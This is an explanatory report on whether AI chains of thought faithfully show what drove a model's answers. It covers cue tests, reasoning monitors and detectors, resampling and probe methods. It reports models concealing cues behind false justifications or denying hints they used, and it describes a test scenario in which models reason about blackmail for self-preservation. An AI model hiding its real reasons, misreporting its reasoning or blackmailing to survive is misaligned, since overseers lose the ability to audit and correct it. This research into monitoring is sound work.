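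| Cue words in the thinking text | Cue words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An auditor who sees only the answers would find cue words in about a third of these cases and miss 63% of the cases where the words appeared somewhere.

The more practical matter is how much an auditor can conclude from silence. Suppose that a cue moves the answer in 30% of decisions, which is within the range of averages that Young found for the 12 models. Suppose also, generously, that a model never mentions a cue that did not influence it. If an answer contains no cue words, the chance that the cue moved it is

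(0.30 × 0.672) / (0.30 × 0.672 + 0.70) ≈ 22%

where 0.672 is the share of influenced cases with a silent answer. Reading the answer has lowered the estimate only from 30% to 22%. Silence in the thinking text, which occurred in 12.2% of the cases, lowers it to about 5%. With the judge's stricter count from *Lie to Me*, in which 30.3% of the texts fail to credit the cue, the figure is about 11%. An answer that doesn't mention an influence is therefore very weak evidence that there was none, and the original chain of thought is considerably better evidence. A customer who receives a reasoning summary is probably somewhere in between, but Young tested only open-weight models, whose original text is available.

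The gap doesn't prove that the models conceal things, because the prompt asked for exactly one option. In most of the high-gap cases that Young read, the visible answer was a bare letter, which couldn't mention the professor or anything else. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had cue words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers.

Other cases are harder to excuse. On a medical question, Step-3.5-Flash relied on the stolen answer key and then attributed its choice to "the given information". On the same question, DeepSeek-R1 justified the cued answer by explaining that dilute urine keeps minerals from building up on a catheter, an argument Young did not find in its thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would not say outright that the cued option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young read a little over 60 cases closely, so these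 examples show that this behavior occurs, but not how often.

The word search misses paraphrases and also counts words that have nothing to do with the cue. For example, one search term for the earlier-answer cue was "consistent", which is common in ordinary reasoning ("this is consistent with option B"). The search found cue words in 87.8% of thinking texts, but many of those texts may not attribute the answer to the cue.

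### The case that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from results of this kind: a chain of thought is not sufficient, without further checks, to explain how a model reached its answer. They set three conditions for a faithful one:

- The stated reasons follow sound procedure, such as valid logic or the applicable law.
- They are causally relevant. If someone could replace a stated reason with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer, that reason did no work.
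- They are complete, in that they disclose all the relevant causes.

The paper's later version, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), lists four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. It also requires the explanation to describe a "correct causal abstraction" of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that still gets the causes right.

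Besides the cue tests, Barez and colleagues point to mistakes that models correct without comment. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of the correct 13, then uses 13 a few lines later when it adds up the sides. The written steps lead to a different result, so the 13 must have come from some other computation. They also cite research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size with other calculations. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

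Barez and colleagues attribute these omissions to the fact that a transformer does many things in parallel, while text is sequential. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar ones from its training. Its stated reasoning would include at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from smaller models.

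They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought still presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Claude explained its addition after answering, so the explanation is little evidence about text written before an answer. A careful reader can catch the switch from 16 to 13 because it is visible on the page, unlike an unmentioned cue. The condition of sound procedure is also questionable, because a model that decides by a bad rule and reports it accurately would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a faithful account of a wrong decision has to contain the mistake.

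The argument from parallel computation shows that the text must leave something out, but most of what it omits doesn't matter to an auditor. The housing office needs to know about the order of the list, not which routes the model used to multiply two numbers. The cue tests matter more here because they show that the text sometimes omits the factor that decided the answer.

Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then justify it with textbook reasoning, which a doctor could still use to check the diagnosis. They reply that such text invites too much trust and can hide a bias that only an examination of the real process would reveal. Both points hold, because the doctor can check the diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it, but an auditor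 needs to know that to find out whether the model treats some patients differently. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chains of thought for communication and adding causal tests before anyone relies on them for important decisions.

### METR's reply: hard reasoning has to show

METR accepts that chains of thought leave things out, but disputes that this makes them useless for monitoring. Like Korbak and colleagues, it treats the text as working memory for hard tasks. (*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar view, that the text is "externalized computational state".) A model can use a simple cue such as "the professor says D" without writing anything, but if the cue is a puzzle it must solve, the working should appear in the text.

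To test this, METR collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing would almost never succeed, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue, a note in a software log, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked each model to decode them without a chain of thought. A clue counted as requiring written reasoning if the model assigned the correct solution a probability of 1% or less.

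METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues by Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Only three had a chain of thought that plausibly left out both the main steps of decoding the clue and any mention that the model was using one.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were hard. METR gives a hypothetical example of a model that claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then works through the rest of the clue correctly. Under the relaxed definition, this reasoning is faithful because it includes the steps, and that is enough for someone trying to detect that the model used a clue. But it gives a false source for the numbers, which would mislead an auditor who wants to know where the answer came from.

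METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether a model had solved a problem honestly. The detector was given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the prompt with the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. The score used by Guan and colleagues multiplies these two rates, giving 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, the detector caught about 99% of the runs that used them.

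These figures are impressive, but most of the detector's alarms could be false where misconduct is rare. If 100 runs out of 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that did not, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring. The runs with clues involved problems that the model could not solve, while the runs without clues involved problems that it had solved at least once, so the detector may have partly responded to whether the mathematics looked competent. METR acknowledges that the two groups came from different kinds of prompt, and that it had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all.

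The limits METR itself describes matter most for ordinary audits. METR expects complex plans, such as sabotage, to be visible in the reasoning text, but says that simple influences may not appear there at all. Its examples include flattering a user and taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé. The housing model's preference for the first request in the list is another simple influence of this kind.

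*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how such influences escape notice. Reasoning involves many small choices, and hidden information can tip them while every sentence remains plausible. In the housing case, there is a defensible argument for either repair, so the order of the list can determine which one is chosen without producing a logical error for a reader to find. The post argues that such nudges may cause some harm but can't support complex scheming, so they do little to weaken monitoring. This may be true for someone looking for schemes, but a discrimination case can consist entirely of nudges.

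### Omission or falsehood

A different objection to the cue test, from Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that a text that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A few paragraphs can't include everything in a computation spread over a whole network, yet the cue test counts one particular omission as proof that the rest is untrue. They would say the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

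They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then reasoned that if the model merely lacks room to mention everything, some of its attempts should mention the cue, whereas more attempts would not help a model whose text is truly unfaithful. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts credits the cue. If n attempts moved to the cued answer and c of those credit the cue, then

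faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The published score averages this over many questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 0.5. When the cue was a data tag or a pattern of black squares that marked an option, more attempts made almost no difference for any of the three.

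The measure is more lenient than it looks. If 100 attempts moved to the cued answer and 10 of them credit the cue, faithful@16 is about 84%. But an auditor has only the text from the day of the decision, and the chance that a single text credits the cue is 10%.

A rising curve also doesn't establish that rationales that omit the cue are merely incomplete, since the score rises with the number of attempts, k, whenever the model occasionally credits the cue. Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional luck would produce similar curves for all cues, whereas theirs differ sharply. But if a model credits the data tag in one attempt out of a thousand, 16 attempts bring the score to only about 1.6%, which looks flat on a chart. Differences in how often the model credits each cue could therefore explain the whole pattern.

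Their judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it flagged as crediting the cue actually did so, and it flagged only 31% of all the texts that did. They repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no cue words, and those results held. The faithful@k scores are more vulnerable to these errors because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a text wrongly.

Their better evidence comes from measuring how much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning. They gave a model the original question without the cue, together with the reasoning it had written when the cue was present. (Other researchers alter the reasoning itself to find out which parts matter.) The reasoning made the cued answer more likely even where it never mentioned the cue, so it was at least not just added after the model had settled on an answer. In most settings the cue also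 had a direct effect that bypassed the reasoning. For gemma-3-4b-it, this direct effect was larger than the effect through the reasoning on two of the three sets of questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) looked for a link between whether a model mentions a cue and how much the cue influences its answer. It measured influence by copying the model's internal values from one run into another and seeing how far the answer changed back. Across about 30 texts, the correlation was 0.006, which is practically zero. The sample is small and the researchers had selected it for strong effects, so they don't conclude that mention and influence are unrelated.

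Whether a rationale omits reasons or gives false ones affects what an auditor should do with the reasons it states. If the housing model weighed the wiring but was also swayed by the order of the list, then "the leak could reach the wiring" is true but partial, and the auditor can keep it and look for other reasons. If the wiring made no difference, the auditor should discard the sentence. The cue test can't separate these cases because it checks only whether the text mentions the cue. Outright denial is easier to classify. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then used the hint to answer it.

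If a model ranks a tenant's repair second because of the order of the list and its rationale omits this, the tenant has received the wrong explanation, even if we call the rationale merely incomplete.

### What planted cues can't show about ordinary use

An acknowledgement rate covers only cases in which a planted cue changed the model's answer, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the model's everyday reasoning is honest, or that it discloses 70% of its influences. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, object that this discards the information in all the other cases. If a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, makes a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, the test doesn't record that influence, though a user might well want to know about it.

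Planted cues are also unusually easy to name. A model can quote "A Stanford professor believes the answer is D" from its prompt, but it has no such sentence to quote for a tendency to prefer applicants who write formally, which may come from thousands of training examples. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each test of this kind is tied to a particular task or shortcut, so researchers have to design a new one for every setting. They can test only for influences they have thought of. The results also depend on presentation. METR found that acknowledgement rates changed when the prompt presented the same type of clue differently.

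Young's questions have four options and one correct answer, so a changed answer is easy to see. Most office decisions have no answer key, and the result may be a paragraph of advice whose emphasis shifts slightly, a change that is harder to see.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It examines hiring, loan and university admission decisions for factors that affect the outcome but that the model's reasoning seldom mentions. For loans, it uses 2,500 synthetic applications. Its statistical test, McNemar's, compares pairs of decisions on applications that differ in one factor. If changing the factor turns b rejections into approvals and c approvals into rejections, the test statistic is

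(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic excludes pairs in which the decision stays the same. Suppose b is 60 and c is 30. The statistic is then 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 16 times in 10,000. That would be convincing if only one factor were tested. But a search that tries 50 factors will turn up some flukes, so a standard correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 50, which lowers it to 1 in 1,000. This factor does not meet that threshold.

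A search like this can reveal that a lender's model favours one group of applicants and that this preference rarely appears in its stated reasoning. The search requires thousands of paired decisions, and it still can't show whether group membership decided a particular applicant's case.

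## Which written steps cause the answer

A lender that wants to know what decided a single application needs a causal trace, an account of what produced the answer that is based on interventions rather than the model's own explanation. The chain of thought is the easiest place to intervene because it is text. Researchers can delete or rewrite a sentence, or have the model start again from the middle, and see whether the answer changes.

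### How a step can matter without explaining anything

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They need the words to continue after each reset, so the words affect the solution. But the person may do three sums in their head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

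In computing, the information that a process needs in order to continue is its state, while a log records what the process has done. Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is state and that readers mistake it for a log. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones:

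42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

Suppose the program stores only the numbers. Each of the first five is a cause of the 42, since changing any of them changes the result, but the list doesn't show that the program multiplies and adds them. A second program could also reach 42 while storing only some of the numbers and recomputing the others when it needs them. A third could reach 42 while adding 10 to each number before storing it and subtracting 10 when reading it back, so its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

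So text can drive a computation while leaving out most of it, or while using words in a private sense. Language models certainly leave out most of their computation, because a transformer reuses internal results from earlier positions that never appear in the text. Whether they also use words in a private sense is an empirical question that the Catalan programs can't answer.

### The first interventions

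The standard tests date from 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tampered with the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They did four things to each text:

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it.
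- **Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the original model continued from there.
- **Paraphrase.** Another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. If the original wording had carried hidden information, accuracy should have fallen.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the extra computation was enough without the words.

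In one algebra question, a written number clearly affected the answer. The first model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. After the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra set, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The text could also influence answers strongly without improving accuracy much. A set of logic questions showed the second-strongest dependence on the text, although reasoning improved accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

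Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, and the dots did not improve it. This is evidence against a private code like the one the third Catalan program uses, at least in a 2023 model whose reasoning averaged four sentences.

A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often reach the answer without written reasoning. They acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's internal process. Each test could rule out one way of being unfaithful, but they could not be sure they had thought of every way.

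### Why deleting a sentence can mislead

Reasoning models now write hundreds of sentences and often correct themselves, which makes the results of simple tampering harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor deletes the sentence about the wiring from the housing model's reasoning, and the model writes it again two lines later. The answer stays the same, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the wiring didn't matter.

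In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use resampling to test how a sentence affects the answer. They cut the text just before the sentence, have the model write many new continuations, and compare the answers. If the same idea comes back later, they cut again. They call the number of cuts needed to remove an idea its resilience.

They applied this to a test scenario in which four reasoning models blackmail someone. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take self-preservation to be the motive. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Sentences that formed a plan affected the blackmail rate much more.

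This shows that a stated motive can have almost no effect on what follows. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because the scenario itself could push a model towards protecting itself whether or not any sentence mentions it, and resampling the text wouldn't remove that push. The July 2026 investigation counted motives from sentences that stated them, and the investigators couldn't resample those sentences because the research model had been deactivated.

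Inserted text has a different weakness, because a sentence the model would not have written may have little effect on it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by writing sentences that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern and inserting them into the reasoning. On average these had almost no effect. When they instead sampled many candidate sentences from the model at that point and kept one with the desired meaning, the effect was much larger and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So if an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the original sentence had no effect.

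Truncation misleads in another way. Imagine a solution that starts with a clever plan, followed by two pages of routine calculation. If a researcher demands the answer straight after the plan, the model gets it wrong, so the plan seems worthless and the last few calculations get the credit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model finish its reasoning from each point, 100 times, and compare two distributions of answers:

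importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The "without S" distribution includes only continuations in which the model replaced sentence S with one of a different meaning. Calculations were the most important sentences under truncation, but plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and try again, were the most important under resampling. The sample was small, with 20 responses to ten mathematics problems, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the choice of intervention.

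### Advantage: how much one step changes the odds

The divergence grows whether a step makes the final answer more likely, makes it less likely, or only moves probability among wrong answers, so it can't distinguish these cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) avoids this problem by using a measure from reinforcement learning. Let s be the prompt plus all the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. The reference answer is the one the model originally gave.

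V(s) = the probability that a continuation from s ends in that answer

Q(s, a) = the same probability after adding step a

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A is the step's advantage. A positive value means the step made the eventual answer more likely, and a negative value means the step made it less likely. If the reference is the correct answer instead, A measures how much the step helped the model get the problem right.

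Nobody can read these probabilities off the model, so the researchers estimate them:

1. They split the response into steps at blank lines.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model writes 50 new continuations.
3. The share that ends in the original answer is the estimate of V at that boundary.
4. Since Q for one step is V at the next boundary, subtracting neighbouring values gives the advantage of every step.

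Their opening example is a competition geometry problem in which the model stops to check itself twice. The first check begins, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." The second, much later, begins, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Most readers would give them equal weight. The first left the probability of the final answer where it was, so its advantage is 0. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of one point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%:

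A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

#### Separating jumps from noise

If the true probability is 52%, an estimate from 50 continuations will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates by about ten. In the worst case, comparing 50 continuations with another 50 reliably detects only changes of about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take nearly 400 continuations per boundary, and a response can have hundreds of steps.

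The researchers get round this by assuming that the probability stays level for a while, then jumps. An algorithm divides the series into level stretches and pools all the continuations in each one, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250. The researchers call a step consequential if the algorithm finds a jump there, the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points, and it belongs to that step rather than a neighbour. Of 17,310 candidate jumps, 7,563 passed.

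The assumption fails when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations where the climb took five steps, the method attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. About 4% to 13% of the real series, depending on the model, showed signs of such a climb.

Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, wrote on mathematics problems with its "thinking" mode off, and a smaller share with it on. They were more common on hard problems. When the model judged 100 moral anecdotes, suggesting an answer in the prompt reduced the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%.

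#### What a zero means

Advantage measures whether a step changed the expected outcome, not whether the model needed it, so a necessary step can have zero advantage. In the example of the ball under one of five cups, a reliable model that writes down the ball's position after every swap will reach the right cup in nearly every continuation from any point. V is therefore close to 1 throughout, and every written position has an advantage near zero, even though the model needs those positions to find the ball. The researchers give a similar example with a logical expression and accept this consequence.

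A continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning still to come, so a high chance of a correct answer at that point may mean only that the model can reliably solve the problem by reasoning. One of their own conclusions seems to overlook this. With thinking mode on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, which they take to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

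In the housing case, suppose that 97% of continuations sampled from the prompt alone put the leak first. No sentence can then raise that share by more than three percentage points, so the wiring sentence correctly won't count as consequential. But the method won't detect the real cause, the order of the list, because the prompt gives the same order in every continuation. To test for it, the auditor would also have to reverse the list.

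### Whether readers can pick out the important steps

Resampling matters partly because readers struggle to identify which sentences affect later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on 80 people with university degrees. Each participant answered 50 questions about the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple mathematics problems. Each question marked a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the later sentence if it were deleted. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they were shown what the later sentence would change to. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the majority choice was right only about 40% of the time.

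One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. For the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters.", the right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". A sensible reader would instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

In that example, the deletion changed what the model wrote next, but perhaps only the order, and the models solved all these problems correctly anyway. The result is good evidence that people can't predict how a model's text will continue, but weaker evidence that they would miss a sentence that decided the answer.

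*Legibility is Not Interpretability* asked language models to find the consequential steps in a response. Ordinary judges read the response and rated every step. Critics were the same models after further training on responses whose consequential steps the researchers had already measured. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the truly consequential steps first. A random ranking scores roughly 0.02. Even a perfect model could not reach 1 because the measured labels contain noise, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half.

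| | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the ceiling. Critics did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. Someone who checked only the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest would find that 55–60% were consequential in responses with a wrong answer, and 8–16% in responses with a correct one.

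Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the sentence that states the answer, which is easy to find. Obvious mistakes may also stand out more than good ideas do. A step's advantage also depends on what the model would have written in its place, which the text doesn't show. If the model would have found the sign error ten lines later anyway, the same sentence about point A would have an advantage near zero.

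The scores in the table are for mathematics written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. No judge had more than 32 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better, although the larger judges tested hardly beat the smaller ones.

### Hard problems, easy problems and settled answers

The variation between question sets in 2023 suggested that task difficulty affects how much the text matters. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this directly. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 in an arithmetic problem, or rewrite a step in a biology question to state confidently that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. The table shows how often the model then ended with a wrong answer.

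| Model | School mathematics | Academic exams | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The columns differ in the kind of mistake as well as in difficulty, since only the school mathematics had altered numbers. To separate the two, Jia and Mu also altered numbers in hard arithmetic and planted verbal mistakes in school mathematics. Gemma's continuations went wrong 64.5% of the time in the hard arithmetic and 6.5% of the time in the school mathematics. In a regression on all 28,584 Gemma continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation. Jia and Mu put most trust in a comparison within the academic exams, which share one format. The error rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

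The direction of the effect seems secure, though the exact rates seem uncertain. Two people checked a sample from the hard reasoning tasks and found that many answers the software had marked wrong were right. In a random sample, they found a rate of 24% for those tasks, against 44% by the original labels. That 24% is still higher than the 15% they found for the exams and the zero for school mathematics.

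DeepSeek's model, which had learned from R1's long reasoning, resisted planted mistakes much better than the other two. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work. Its rates also don't rise steadily with difficulty, which they attribute partly to how they selected its responses.

A model that reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its chain of thought may still depend on the rest of what it wrote, so they go too far in calling the chain decorative. If the chain has a 7 where the question says 2, the model can go back to the question. Its recovery shows that it doesn't follow that sentence blindly. The experiment also can't reliably distinguish ignoring a mistake from noticing it. The share of recoveries that the judge counted as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on which of four instructions it received.

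Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the same problem without planting anything. At many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe, a small classifier, to the model's internal values. They forced an answer by cutting the reasoning short and prompting the model to choose. They also gave only the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the answer the model had committed to, if any.

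On general exam questions, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate near the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare how the probe's and the monitor's accuracy change over the course of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard science questions the monitor's accuracy lagged behind the probe's.

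In one response, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. An auditor who assumed that the model decided during the third comparison would place the decision far too late.

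But a model's answer can still change after a probe gives a high reading. In another response, about the output of a Python command, the probe also reached 90% for option B. Anyone who stopped reading there would have missed step 38, which decided the answer. In that step, the model considered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed too.

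Moments like this one, where the model backtracks or has a sudden realisation, indicate real changes more reliably than the rest of the text, but less reliably than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe showed large shifts. In DeepSeek-R1's exam responses, they occurred at 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and at 4.5% otherwise. The researchers also looked for a consistent order, such as the internal shift coming before the written remark, but found none that held across models and question sets.

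### Influences that no single sentence carries

All these methods look for particular steps, but some influences are spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a cue, a professor's supposed opinion, had influenced the answer without being mentioned. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they copied this reasoning into a prompt without the cue, but they added it one sentence at a time and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The share of continuations that ended in the professor's answer usually rose gradually along the text. The cue also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which gave it fewer occasions to reconsider.

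A search for consequential steps would find nothing in a text like this, or would blame one sentence for the work of thirty. One way round the problem is to group similar sentences from many texts. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using the same résumé under names that suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and sorted the sentences into 32 groups per résumé. They could then calculate how much each type of remark changed the chance of an interview:

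effect = average of [ p(yes, after the sentence) − p(yes, before the sentence) ]

Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no", and mentions of something irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did the same. Because the résumé never changed, the researchers could also compare how often the model made each type of remark for a Black woman and for a white man. Even when no sentence states a bias, it can show up as a difference in how often the model mentions a damaging reason.

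### What measurements inside the model add

Probes can find information in a model that its text doesn't reveal, as they did with "New World Order", but the model may not be using that information. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore a planted mistake, correct it or follow it. The best was right 75.3% of the time, about eight points better than always guessing the most common outcome. They then tried to change the outcome by adding the pattern that the probe relied on to the model's internal values as it wrote. This never worked in 726 runs where the model had ignored the mistake. Combining eight patterns at the highest strength changed 14 of 57 runs where it had followed the mistake. These probes were far better at predicting the behaviour than at changing it, though other kinds of internal intervention might succeed.

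Probes also learn the errors in their training labels. The same type of probe scored 99.9% with labels from a simple keyword rule but 75.0% with better labels. The higher score came partly from detecting the type of mistake that the researchers had planted.

A more direct intervention is to block the model's attention, the mechanism through which transformers draw on earlier text. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, which unlike deletion leaves the text in place, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Across 20 responses, the results agreed only loosely with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, since blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through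 the sentences in between. Both are legitimate meanings of "cause", but an auditor who wants a list of the sentences that mattered would get a different list from each method.

Attribution graphs give the most detail. For a given prompt, each graph maps which of a model's internal features activate which others to produce a particular output token. The finding about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from this kind of research. According to Jia and Mu, the method can distinguish real computation from rationalisation, but it is labour-intensive and has so far covered only individual examples. Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the responses. Those that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and the model runs again for each token. Boppana and colleagues note that tools built to examine one token or one layer at a time scale poorly to text this long.

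Resampling does not have this problem with length, but it takes a lot of compute. Responses in the same study averaged 144 sentences. A full analysis with 100 continuations from each sentence would generate about 7,200 times as much text as the original response, since each continuation would be about half the response's length on average. Resampling also requires the original chain of thought and continued access to the model that wrote it.

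## Why faithfulness scores differ from study to study

Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but another of his labelling methods gave 94.8% for the same 1,193 texts.

### Three ways to label the same text

Young applied three methods to all 10,276 cases in which a written cue had changed a model's answer:

- **Keyword search.** A program looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as acknowledgement. It found one in 74.4% of cases.
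- **Search plus panel.** Texts without a match go to three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decide by majority vote. This gave 82.6%.
- **Sonnet judge.** Claude Sonnet 4 labels every case and decides whether the cue was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer. This gave 69.7%.

Young explains in *Lie to Me* that the panel answered the same question as the Sonnet judge, but it never saw a text that contained a keyword. The combined method therefore applies a loose standard to texts with the expected words and a strict one to the rest. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of each text, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Half the chains of thought from OLMo-3-7B-Think were longer than 3,818 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed an acknowledgement in them.

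It is unclear how much the panel added. Young's keyword search results average 74.4% when broken down by model but about 82% when broken down by cue, and the higher figure would mean the panel added almost nothing. The totals for the other two methods agree across both breakdowns, so the comparison between those methods is safer.

### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

In Young's example, a text mentions the professor's suggestion of B and continues, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The keyword search counts this as acknowledgement, but the Sonnet judge does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor's agreement as a coincidence.

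The judge can also count a mention that the keyword search does not. In another example, a model picks the answer that seems "most consistent with the expected format". The phrase contains none of the search's keywords, but the judge classifies it as an indirect reference to the data tags.

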